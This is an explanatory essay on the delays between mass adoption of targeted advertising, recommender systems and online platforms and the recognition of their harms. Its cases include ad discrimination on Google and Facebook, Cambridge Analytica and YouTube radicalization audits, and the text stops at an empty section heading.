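# How Long Past Digital Technologies Took to Have Their Harms Recognized After Mass Adoption

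## The technologies, and the dates that define a delay

Targeted advertising, recommender systems and online platforms were all used by very large numbers of people before anyone had established what harm they might do. The delay is the time between that mass adoption and the point when researchers, regulators and courts took up the question. AI chatbots have since spread faster than any of the three, so the length of the earlier delays is of some practical interest.

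The length of a delay depends on its start and end dates, which people choose differently. Counting from a product's launch gives a longer delay than counting from when the product became common, and stopping at the first statement of concern gives a shorter delay than stopping at a court ruling. Two writers can therefore agree on every fact about a product and still report delays several years apart.

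### How the three technologies work

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each person from a stock far too large to look through. Video sites, music services, shops and social networks all use one. The service records each person's clicks, likes, searches, minutes watched and accounts followed. A rough first pass cuts millions of items to a few hundred candidates. A statistical model fitted to past behaviour then predicts how the person would react to each candidate. The service combines the predictions into one score per item, sorts by score and shows the top of the list. It then records what the person does next and uses that to shape the next list.

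The order in which a site ranks videos depends heavily on what its score rewards. Suppose a site predicts that a viewer has a 30% chance of finishing a two-minute clip and a 10% chance of finishing a twenty-minute lecture. If the site ranks by the chance of finishing, the clip comes first. If it ranks by expected minutes (counting only finished views), the lecture comes first, with 2.0 minutes against 0.6. Neither score measures whether a video is true or good for the viewer, so a ranking can do harm without anyone at the company having made a decision about that video.

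A targeted-advertising system does a similar kind of matching for advertisers who pay. Google AdSense, which places ads on other companies' websites, is a well-documented early case. At its launch, according to Google (2003), website owners pasted a short piece of code into a page, and Google paid them for each click on the ads that appeared there. Advertisers supplied ads, keywords and the most they would pay per click. From November 2005, according to Google's *Introducing content bids* (2005), they could set separate bids for search pages and other websites, with a minimum of one cent. Google also let them bid per thousand views instead of per click, which eWeek's *Google Reinvents AdWords with Auctioned CPM Ads* described as a threat to publishers who sold their own banner space.

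When a reader opens the page, Google's software identifies the page's subject and looks for ads with matching keywords. Google (2005) gave the example of an advertiser with terms such as "NBA finals" and "courtside tickets". The software infers that their common subject is basketball and puts the ad beside basketball stories. An auction among the matching advertisers determines which ads appear. Google (2003) ranked ads by click-through rate, the share of viewers who click, as well as by price, so ads that people ignore rank lower. Whether the reader clicks becomes data for later auctions.

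Until 2009 this system relied mainly on the page the reader was viewing. In March of that year Google began a trial that also used the reader's browsing history. According to Google's *Making ads more interesting* (2009), the company would use the sites a person had visited to assign categories such as sports or pets to that person's browser, then show matching ads on its partner sites and on YouTube.

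An online platform is a service on which users supply most of the content, goods or messages and the company supplies the means of finding them. The company stores users' posts and a record of who follows whom, applies its rules about what may stay up, and shows each person a selection. A recommender system usually makes that selection, and a targeted-advertising system usually funds it. People on Facebook or YouTube therefore encounter all three technologies on the same screen, so an observer who sees them come to harm there cannot easily tell which one is responsible.

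### Five dates and two delays

Five dates mark the path from a product's spread to a response:

- Mass adoption is the first year in which a product has 100 million monthly users worldwide. Where the harm falls within one country, it is the first year in which the product reaches a quarter of that country's adults.
- First public warning is the first dated public statement, by a named person or body, that the product causes the harm in question.
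- First measurement is the first published study that measures the harm with a stated method and a comparison, for instance between people with the product and people without it.
- Official recognition is the first time a regulator, court, legislature or public-health authority states that the harm exists or is serious enough to act on.
- Corrective action is the first binding or company-wide change to the product made because of the harm.

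Two delays follow by subtraction:

evidence delay = year of first measurement − year of mass adoption

recognition delay = year of official recognition − year of mass adoption

The dates may not fall in this order. A regulator can act before any study appears, and a warning can come while a product still has few users. If a study comes out before the product reaches 100 million users, the evidence delay is negative.

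A first public warning must claim that the technology causes harm, so Google's statement in its 2009 announcement that tailored advertising "does raise questions about user choice and privacy" does not count. A first measurement counts even if its comparison is poor. Its date therefore marks when evidence began, and researchers may argue over that evidence for years.

Measuring delays in whole years is also imprecise. A harm measured eleven months after mass adoption can have a delay of zero years if both dates fall in the same calendar year, while one measured two months after can have a delay of one year. This error hardly matters for a ten-year delay, but it can be nearly as large as a one-year delay. A set of delays also has statistical biases, mainly because the slowest discoveries about recent products have not happened yet.

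### When each product reached 100 million users

Facebook's adoption is easy to date because the company published running totals of its users. It had 100 million active users in August 2008 (Associated Press, 2012), four and a half years after its founding on 4 February 2004 (The Irish Times, *Facebook timeline*).

The YouTube figures come from Comscore, a firm that tracks web use through a large panel of volunteers. Comscore (2006) counted 63 million visitors worldwide in July 2006, Comscore's *Media Alert* (2006) reported 81 million in September, and Comscore (2007) reported 120 million in December, up from roughly 6 million a year before. Comscore's rankings left out phones, internet cafés and anyone under 15, so YouTube may have crossed the threshold somewhat earlier than the last months of the year. The most likely year is still 2006, because YouTube had so few visitors at the end of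 2005.

Twitter took longer to reach 100 million monthly users. The first tweet was sent on 21 March 2006 (Pew Research Center, 2013). In September 2011 Twitter's chief executive, Dick Costolo, announced that 100 million users logged in at least once a month, half of them daily (Mangalindan, 2011), and the company repeated the total on its blog (Twitter, 2011). Instagram launched in October 2010 and passed 100 million monthly users by 26 February 2013, according to its co-founder (Systrom, 2013).

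AdSense has no exact date of mass adoption, partly because nobody signs up to see an ad, so only the people reached can be counted. In November 2005 Google put the reach of its network of websites at over 64% of internet users. comScore counted 741 million people online in December 2006, 10% more than a year earlier, which implies about 674 million at the end of 2005. If the 64% held worldwide, AdSense reached some 430 million people, and a quarter of that would be enough to count as mass adoption. comScore (2007) later recorded 131 million visitors to Google's ad network in July 2007 in the United States alone. That was 73% of the American internet audience, compared with 88% for Advertising.com. The latest defensible date for AdSense is therefore 2005, and delays counted from it are, if anything, too short.

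OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and the chatbot reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to Inquirer Business' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). Analysts at the bank UBS made the estimate using data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb. TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach the same number.

| Product | Launch | 100 million monthly users | Time taken | Basis of the count |
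|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AdSense | 2003 | by November 2005 | under 3 years | share of internet users reached, Google |
| YouTube | 2005 | late 2006 | 1 to 2 years | panel estimate, Comscore |
| Facebook | February 2004 | August 2008 | 4.5 years | company total, Associated Press |
| Twitter | March 2006 | September 2011 | 5.5 years | company total, Mangalindan |
| Instagram | October 2010 | by February 2013 | under 2.5 years | company total, Systrom |
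| ChatGPT | November 2022 | January 2023 | 2 months | analysts' estimate, Inquirer Business |

### One harm, several starting dates

These dates are for products, but critics often blame a particular feature. Two common targets are the ranked feed, which orders posts by predicted interest instead of by time, and infinite scroll, which loads more content as the reader nears the bottom of the page. Companies tend to add such features to products that people already use, and a harm caused by a feature can't have begun before the feature existed, even if the product is much older.

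Facebook's effect on students' mental health shows how much the choice of start date changes the delay. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin published a study of it in November 2022. The American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022) explains that Facebook reached some American colleges before others, so the economists could compare students with and without it. Students on campuses with Facebook reported feeling hopeless more often, by almost 0.1 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely answers vary from person to person). If this study is treated as the first measurement, though earlier work may have a better claim, the evidence delay is 18 years from Facebook's launch in 2004, 16 from September 2006, when it opened to everyone, and 14 from 2008, when it reached 100 million users.

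A delay of 13 years, counted from the Like button, cannot be right for this harm, because the rollout that the economists studied ended in 2006 and The Irish Times dates the button to February 2009. Nor can the long delay be explained by researchers waiting for the effect to appear, because the comparison between campuses was complete two years before Facebook reached 100 million users.

The Like button illustrates another difficulty. Facebook had 175 million users in the month the button arrived, according to the Associated Press list. When a company that large gives a feature to all its users, the feature reaches mass adoption on the day of release, with no early period of small-scale use in which someone might notice a problem.

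For AdSense, the gap between product and feature is four years. Harm from ads matched to page content can date from 2005, but harm from tracking people across websites could not have begun on Google's network before the company's 2009 trial. If researchers first measured a harm from tracking in 2015, its evidence delay would be ten years counted from the product and six counted from the feature.

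YouTube's starting date also depends on the country being measured. By comScore's count, 16 million of the site's 63 million visitors in July 2006 were in the United States. It passed 100 million American viewers in January 2009, according to comScore's *YouTube Surpasses 100 Million U.S. Viewers for the First Time* (2009). A quarter of American adults was then a little under 60 million people, so for a harm confined to the United States, the starting date falls between July 2006 and January 2009, up to three years after the worldwide one.

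None of these starting dates is the single correct one. The worldwide product date is useful because every product has one and choosing it doesn't depend on what someone blames for the harm. When a feature is clearly to blame, the feature's date is fairer, but it is best to give both dates.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of why recognition comes late predates all these products. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) reconstructs his argument that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know the harm exists or is coming and can still change the technology. Early on, change is easy but nobody knows enough to justify it, and by the time the harm is plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

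Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change its design or the rules for its use, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time those effects were evident, decades later, cities and industries had grown up around the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it requires changing many others. A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on because, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, they become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life.

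The dates above roughly measure both halves of the dilemma. The evidence delay is how long people remained unaware of a product's harms after it became common. The years between official recognition and corrective action indicate how hard it was to make changes once the authorities accepted the need for them.

Software fits the car example imperfectly, because a company can change a ranking rule for every user overnight, while a carmaker could not do the same with cars already on the road. But the business around the software becomes harder to change over time. Google already had more than 100,000 advertisers in March 2003, and website owners were soon earning income from the same system, so a change in targeting would have cost many people money. The period before a business becomes this hard to change has also shrunk. Facebook took 54 months to reach 100 million users, and ChatGPT took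 two months.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. Since prediction fails, he argued, people should prefer corrigible technologies, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers quote the dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment and making experts less dogmatic.

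Croy raises a serious objection to corrigibility. Monitoring a technology and keeping the ability to reverse course cost money, and in the technology's early days nobody can say how much is worth spending. If nobody in 1908 could foresee polluted air, nobody could have priced a system for detecting it. The money would also be wasted if the mistakes turned out to be rare or trivial, so deciding how much to spend requires some ability to predict them.

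Croy thinks people can often forecast a new technology's consequences to some degree. They could do this much better for the electric car of 1990 than for the car of 1908, because the electric car was less of a novelty and they had already lived with petrol cars. AI chatbots are arguably more like the electric car. They are new, but they arrived after two decades of experience with other products that collect data on their users and reach very large numbers of people, and that experience gives some idea of which harms to look for first.

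## Targeted advertising: discrimination and misuse of personal data

Two harms of targeted advertising are documented well enough to trace by date. One is discrimination, where people see or miss an ad for a job or home because of their race or sex. The other is misuse of the personal data that makes targeting possible. Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, has estimated the scale of scam ads internally, but they are a separate issue. Most of the evidence on these two harms concerns Facebook, so most of the delays below run from 2008, when Facebook reached 100 million users.

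### Arrest ads beside people's names

The earliest study to measure discrimination in targeted advertising was of Google's AdSense. In 2012, a search for a person's name often brought up an ad for public records about that person. Some of these ads were neutral, and others suggested that the person had been arrested. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Latanya Sweeney, a researcher at Harvard, tested whether the wording varied with race. She collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names American parents give mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. She searched for each name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried AdSense ads.

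On Reuters.com, which showed more ads, 60% of one records company's ads beside black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% beside white-identifying names. Ads beside black-identifying names were thus 25% more likely to contain the word. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name that drew arrest ads in 81% of searches, about as often as Jermaine. The ads also appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record for the name.

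Sweeney could not establish the cause. The company said it gave Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. If so, searchers' clicks may have produced the pattern. Google's software first showed each version of an ad equally often and then favoured the version that drew more clicks. If searchers clicked the arrest version more often beside a Black name, the software would show it there more often, without anyone at either company choosing that result.

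AdSense had reached mass adoption by 2005, so the evidence delay is eight years. Sweeney's method needed only a list of names and a web browser, so it doesn't explain the delay. Someone first had to suspect a pattern, which is hard to do when a search for one name shows one ad. Even after the study, a 2014 White House report described discrimination by personalized ads as a potential harm, and MediaPost's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Prevent Minorities From Seeing Ads* later said that the concern had seemed largely theoretical at the time.

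### Exclusion options on Facebook

The risk of discrimination through targeted advertising stopped seeming theoretical in October 2016, when ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, bought an ad in Facebook's housing categories. The ad targeted house hunters and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing ads that indicate a racial preference. Facebook replied that its policies banned discriminatory use of its targeting options, and that ethnic affinity was different from race because it was inferred from the pages a member had liked.

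Two weeks later Facebook announced that it would stop letting advertisers filter by ethnicity in housing, job and credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). But a year later, ProPublica could still exclude African Americans, Muslims and people interested in wheelchair ramps from ads. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups and agreed to end targeting by age, gender or ZIP code for housing, job and credit ads, according to the Associated Press' *US charges Facebook with high-tech housing discrimination* (2019). ACLU (2019) expected the changes to take effect that September.

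Official recognition came on 13 August 2018, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed its own complaint against Facebook (HUD, 2019). That was ten years after Facebook's mass adoption but at most four years after the release of its ethnic categories for advertisers, which Facebook said in 2016 were less than two years old. No one needed a statistical study to detect the problem, because the categories were in a menu open to any advertiser and a single purchase proved that they worked.

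### How an auction skews delivery without anyone intending it

Taking options out of the menu changes what advertisers can ask for. It leaves alone the software that decides which members of the chosen audience see the ad. Facebook, like Google, sells each ad space by auction and does not simply take the highest bid. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule:

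total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click on an ad for forestry jobs, and the software predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women would click. Leaving ad quality aside, the ad is worth 2 cents when shown to a man and 1 cent when shown to a woman. If the competing ad is worth 1.5 cents for everybody, the job ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. A twofold difference in predicted interest is enough to keep all women from seeing the ad, so they have no chance to click and correct the prediction. Real auctions have many competing ads with different bids, so the split is less complete, but the job ad still goes disproportionately to men.

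An ad's budget alone can affect whether more men or women see it. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues ran the same ad, changing only its daily budget, from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. The likely reason is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a low-budget campaign loses those auctions. An employer with a small budget can end up advertising mostly to men without knowing it.

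### Why outsiders needed paired ads

The people involved cannot see either effect. A woman does not know which job ads she was not shown. An advertiser sees totals for its own campaign but has nothing to compare them with. Facebook's reports broke audiences down by age, gender and location but never by race. A mostly male audience might also have an innocent explanation, such as more men being online when the ad ran.

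Facebook had the records that could have settled the matter, but a spokesperson told ProPublica that it had declined, citing privacy, to give HUD data on who was actually seeing ads. In a statement quoted by the Associated Press, the company said HUD wanted sensitive user data "without adequate safeguards". Researchers therefore had to buy ads themselves to study who saw them.

Ali and colleagues ran sets of ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and varied only each ad's content and the page it linked to. Time of day and competition from other advertisers affect all the ads in a set equally, so they can't explain a difference between them. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to upload lists of white voters from one group of media markets and Black voters from another. They could then infer race from Facebook's report on location.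 They repeated the test for the housing ads with the regions swapped, in case geography was responsible.

Job ads in the lumber industry reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% women, and ads for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The audience for some housing ads was over 72% Black, while for others it was 51% Black. The ads for the whole study cost a little over $8,500.

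One experiment tested whether users caused the skew by clicking. The researchers took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image file still contained the picture. Across all US users, the invisible "male" pictures went to an audience that was 58% men, and the invisible "female" pictures went to one that was 44% men. Since people could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would want them.

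Ali and colleagues state the main limitation of these results, which is that they describe the researchers' own ads and cannot show how housing or job ads in general reach people. The study also measured who saw an ad, so it does not show that anyone lost a home or a job. Skew is not always harmful. An ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, which few people would object to. Housing, employment and credit differ because US law protects access to them.

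The evidence delay for skewed delivery on Facebook is 11 years, from 2008 to 2019. Public warnings came slightly earlier. Peter Romer-Friedman, a lawyer suing over job ads, told ProPublica in March 2019 that his side had been making the point for nearly a year.

### The charge, the settlement and the Variance Reduction System

On 28 March 2019 HUD charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act. Part of the charge concerned the exclusion options, and the rest concerned ad delivery. HUD argued that by grouping users who behave alike, Facebook's software could recreate groups defined by race or sex even when an advertiser wanted to reach everyone. Facebook replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its systems discriminated. Ali and colleagues published such evidence within weeks after the charge. The recognition delay is also 11 years.

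Correcting the problem took four more years. In June 2022 the Justice Department, which had taken over the case, sued Meta and settled on the same day. Meta agreed to drop a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would make the audience that saw a housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it. It also paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed. In January 2023 the department announced the system, called the Variance Reduction System, and its targets. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

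The system compares each group's share of an ad's showings with that group's share of all ads shown over the past 30 days to the people the advertiser targeted. Variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If women received 60% of the showings and men 40%, and the baseline is 50% each, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which means that a tenth of the showings would have to shift from women to men to match the baseline. When variance grows, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to reduce it. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep variance at 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81.0% by race, which it estimates from surnames and ZIP codes.

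Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running identical ads with and without it. They switched it on by labelling an ordinary ad, such as one for golf or a hair product, as a housing ad. In each of 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. However, they had to estimate the baseline from the ads that ran with the system on, which almost guarantees that those ads look accurate. The hair-product ad offers a simpler and more convincing comparison, since its audience was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

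Across all 36 pairs, ads under Meta's system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six tests of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less often. Economists and philosophers call this levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Landlords pay more, and fewer people of any race see the listing. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people at a lower cost, so the loss comes from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

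The researchers also found gaps in the settlement's terms. The targets count showings instead of people, so an ad that a hundred men see once each and one woman sees a hundred times has zero variance. And because every ad counts equally regardless of size, Meta could meet the race target while exempting the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of political ads, which the researchers used as a stand-in, the largest 19% had 78.9% of showings. They offer no evidence that Meta has done this. The outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. But Guidehouse recalculates variance from totals that Meta supplies and cannot independently check them.

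### Education ads, which the settlement left out

The settlement covered housing, and Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. The extension had little effect in the 2025 tests, where the audience for the hair-product ad was still 55–60% Black when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad. The system did not cover education ads.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, paired ads for for-profit colleges with ads for public universities that also offered online degrees and admitted most applicants. For-profit colleges in the United States enrol a larger share of Black students, and studies have linked them to higher loan defaults and lower earnings. When the ads used neutral pictures of a campus or logo, the for-profit ad's audience had a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the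 difference was statistically significant in five. The gap widened when the researchers used pictures from the schools' real ads. In one of these later tests, an ad for DeVry University, which had faced legal scrutiny over its marketing or recruitment, went to an audience that was 52% Black, against 44% for Colorado State University's ad.

The colleges in a pair differ in more than their tax status. For example, users may know one name better, and the researchers could not rule out every such difference. That matters little for a legal claim of disparate impact, which depends on unequal outcomes and leaves the company to justify the cause.

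The evidence delay for education ads is 16 years, counted from 2008, even though the method had existed since 2019 and Meta already had software meant to fix the same fault in housing ads. The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group, sued Meta in February 2025, and a Washington, D.C. court refused to dismiss the case that July, according to *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*, published by the group's lawyers at the Washington Lawyers' Committee. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, wrote that the court considered the alleged practice "archetypal" discrimination. The court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true at that stage, so its ruling doesn't establish them.

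### Cambridge Analytica and the data of friends

In the best-known misuse of personal data on Facebook, an app collected data through a permission that Facebook offered. A person who installed an app could give it access to their friends' details as well as their own, without the friends being asked. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, used this permission to gather data for Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. About 270,000 people logged in through Facebook and took a personality quiz, and Facebook later estimated that Cambridge Analytica may have obtained data on up to 87 million people. Facebook's rules allowed Kogan to collect the data for the app but not to pass it on.

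The *Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using data from this source. Facebook removed the app and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the people affected. In March 2018 the *Observer* and the *New York Times* published an account by a former employee, Christopher Wylie, and evidence that copies of the data had survived. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000 that October. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for breaking a 2012 privacy order. The penalty also covered other conduct, including the use of phone numbers for advertising, and was over 43,000 times the fine in the housing case.

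A newspaper reported the breach one year after the harvesting, the scandal broke after four years, and the American fine came after five. If mass adoption is dated to 2008, the scandal came ten years after it. But the weakness that Kogan exploited was public knowledge much earlier. In 2008 Adrienne Felt and David Evans, of the University of Virginia, examined 150 popular Facebook apps and found that about nine in ten had access to more private data than they needed. That year a Canadian legal clinic complained about Facebook to the country's privacy commissioner. In July 2009 the assistant commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who later led the British investigation of Cambridge Analytica, found that Facebook lacked adequate safeguards to prevent app developers from accessing users' information.

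On that reading, the evidence delay is zero and the recognition delay is one year. The correction was slow. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end apps' access to data about users' friends, but gave existing apps another year. Kogan collected most of the data during that year.

| | Racial exclusion options | Skewed ad delivery | Friends' data open to apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass adoption of Facebook | 2008 | 2008 | 2008 |
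| First public warning | 2016 | 2018 | 2008 |
| First measurement | none needed | 2019 | 2008 |
| Official recognition | 2018 | 2019 | 2009 |
| Corrective action | 2016, incomplete until 2019 | 2023 | 2015 |
| Evidence delay | does not apply | 11 years | 0 years |
| Recognition delay | 10 years | 11 years | 1 year |

### Whether the data swayed votes

The breach certainly happened, but the claim that made it famous, that Cambridge Analytica used the data to swing the 2016 US presidential election, is doubtful. The firm advertised a method of predicting people's personalities from their Facebook activity and sending each type a message written to suit it. This method could change an election only if the predictions were accurate, the tailored ads persuaded people better than ordinary ones, and the persuasion affected their votes.

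Some evidence suggests that matching ads to personality makes them more effective. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that matched ads drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones, in Facebook campaigns that reached 3.5 million people. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected the next year that Facebook's software had chosen who saw each ad, using the same optimization that skews job ads, so the groups being compared may have differed from the start. Results for purchases such as cosmetics also may not carry over to votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections.

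Denham's office closed its inquiry in 2020, concluding that the firm had relied mostly on widely available techniques and that some of its staff doubted how reliable the results were. Nobody has compared voters who saw the firm's ads with similar voters who did not, so a small effect remains possible.

None of the penalties depended on the election claim, since regulators only had to show that Facebook had failed to protect data or had broken its promises about data. But the claim probably affected the timing. The 2015 article had described much the same harvesting and led to no fine. By 2018 Cambridge Analytica had worked for a winning presidential candidate, and many more people wanted to know what it had done.

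## Recommender systems: extremism and political opinion

Recommender systems choose which unpaid posts and videos to show each person by predicting what that person will respond to. Critics say that YouTube's recommendations draw viewers towards extremist videos, and that ranked feeds on Facebook and Twitter change people's political opinions. Researchers have tested both claims in large studies. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the disagreement comes from when the studies were done.

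### From newest-first to predicted engagement

YouTube's early homepage showed everyone much the same videos. In 2008, according to YouTube, the company ranked videos by views, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. That year its engineers began building a system that compares a viewer's habits with those of similar viewers. Clicks were an important signal, but in 2011 the engineers noticed that people often clicked on misleading titles and soon left. In 2012 they added watch time, the minutes a person spends on a video. Views immediately dropped 20%, but the company kept the change.

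Facebook introduced its News Feed on 5 September 2006 (Fortune, 2016). In March 2009 the feed began showing posts live in chronological order. That October Facebook made a ranked version the default, with popular or engaging posts first, according to a timeline in HuffPost. The World Economic Forum's *Facebook's News Feed is 10 years old* (2016) also dates the ranking algorithm to 2009. Twitter, now X, introduced its ranked feed in 2016, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

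Each service already had more than 100 million monthly users when it made ranking the default, so ranking reached mass adoption immediately. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit of Twitter's ranking, reports that users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected for them.

### Warnings about YouTube, and the company's response

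Computer scientists in Ireland raised the problem in *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013). They collected YouTube links that extreme-right Twitter accounts had posted and sorted the channels they led to by topic. For each of several thousand extreme-right channels in English and German, they looked at the ten channels that YouTube's related videos pointed to most strongly. Extreme-right channels outweighed all others, whether the researchers counted only the top suggestion or all ten. They concluded that a few clicks could immerse a viewer in extreme-right material.

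They also anticipated the obvious objection that a list of related videos is supposed to contain related videos. Their study could not answer it, because it had no comparison with what the same viewers would have watched without the suggestions. It therefore counts as a first public warning, though it did not measure the effect of the suggestions.

The claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalize viewers reached a wide public in 2018. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that YouTube drove people to the internet's "darkest corners", and in March the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". By then YouTube attributed 70% of viewing time to its recommendations. The public case rested largely on descriptions of troubling recommendations and stories from people who said YouTube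 had changed them.

Kelleher (2019) reported in *Up Next* that YouTube responded on 25 January 2019, a day after a BuzzFeed investigation. The company said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures or a flat earth. YouTube said the change affected less than 1% of its content, would start in the United States and would leave the videos online.

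At first, the only figures for the effect came from the company. In June, Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) reported that American views of such videos from recommendations had fallen by over 50%. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported more than 30 changes and a 70% fall in the time Americans spent on such videos after a recommendation from a channel they did not subscribe to, comparing January with four weeks in September and October.

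### The first audits of recommendation paths

The first large audit, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, appeared in August 2019, seven months after the announcement. Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) sorted 349 channels into four groups. Alt-right channels openly supported ideas such as a white ethnostate, while Alt-lite channels flirted with those ideas but rejected the label of white supremacy. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discuss controversial subjects, and ordinary media channels served as the comparison.

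The researchers first used more than 72 million comments to follow people over the years. Of the people who commented on a small number of Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3% had previously commented only on Alt-lite channels, and 7.6% only on the Intellectual Dark Web. The share that came from media channels never exceeded 6%. Viewers had therefore moved from milder to more extreme channels, but the researchers could not tell from comments whether the cause was YouTube's suggestions, a friend or the viewers' own curiosity.

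The researchers collected more than 2 million YouTube recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a person who clicks on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following recommended channels for five steps, the simulated person reached an Alt-right channel in about 4% of runs. Following recommended videos instead led to one in about 0.05% of runs.

So there was a path to Alt-right videos, but a narrow one. Ribeiro and colleagues drew no strong conclusions from this, because their simulated user had no viewing history to shape YouTube's recommendations, and because Alt-right videos might have been easier to reach before they started collecting data.

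### Why automated accounts and real viewers gave different answers

Some later researchers improved on this audit by giving automated accounts a viewing history, and others by observing what real people did. Their conclusions seemed to conflict.

Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022), in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, trained 100,000 automated browsers, known as sock puppets. Each one watched 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds each. It then followed the top "up next" suggestion for up to 20 steps. The researchers scored each video by the Twitter users who had shared it:

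slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

Haroon and colleagues scored YouTube videos from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on the well-known political accounts followed by the users who shared them. The score was the number of conservative accounts minus the number of liberal ones, divided by the total, so a video whose sharers followed 30 conservative and 10 liberal accounts would score 0.5. After 20 steps, automated accounts with a right-wing history saw 1.37 times as much right-wing content as at the start, and those with a left-wing history saw 1.32 times as much left-wing content. The right-wing videos also became slightly more extreme, with their average score rising from 0.78 to 0.83. Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube directs users to increasingly radical content.

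Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record what they watched and what YouTube recommended. The researchers counted a video visit as a "rabbit hole" if the viewer followed a recommendation to a channel on the researchers' lists of "alternative" or extremist channels, the channel was more extreme than the previous one, and the viewer subscribed neither to it nor to any other channel of that type. Only 0.01% of video visits met all these conditions. About 3% of participants ever made such a visit to a channel on either list, and 1% made one to an extremist channel.

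Most viewing of these channels came from a small group of people who had expressed strong resentment towards women or Black people in a 2018 survey. They often subscribed to the channels, and about half of the views began with a link from outside YouTube. Three per cent is still a large number of people, since 3% of 250 million American users would be 7.5 million. About a third of them would have reached an extremist channel, and the rest only channels on the "alternative" list, which included Joe Rogan's podcast.

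An automated account accepts every suggestion, so it shows what YouTube offers, whereas a panel of real people shows which suggestions viewers accept. People who don't want extremist videos mostly ignore them or never see them.

The baseline matters just as much. Haroon and colleagues found that the homepages of right-wing puppets were clearly further right than those of centrist puppets, with median scores of 0.29 and −0.04. But the right-wing puppets had watched only videos that scored 0.6 or more, so their homepages were much milder than the videos they had watched. The same results therefore support both the claim that YouTube recommends biased videos and the claim that it recommends less biased videos than the user already watches.

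### The counterfactual bots

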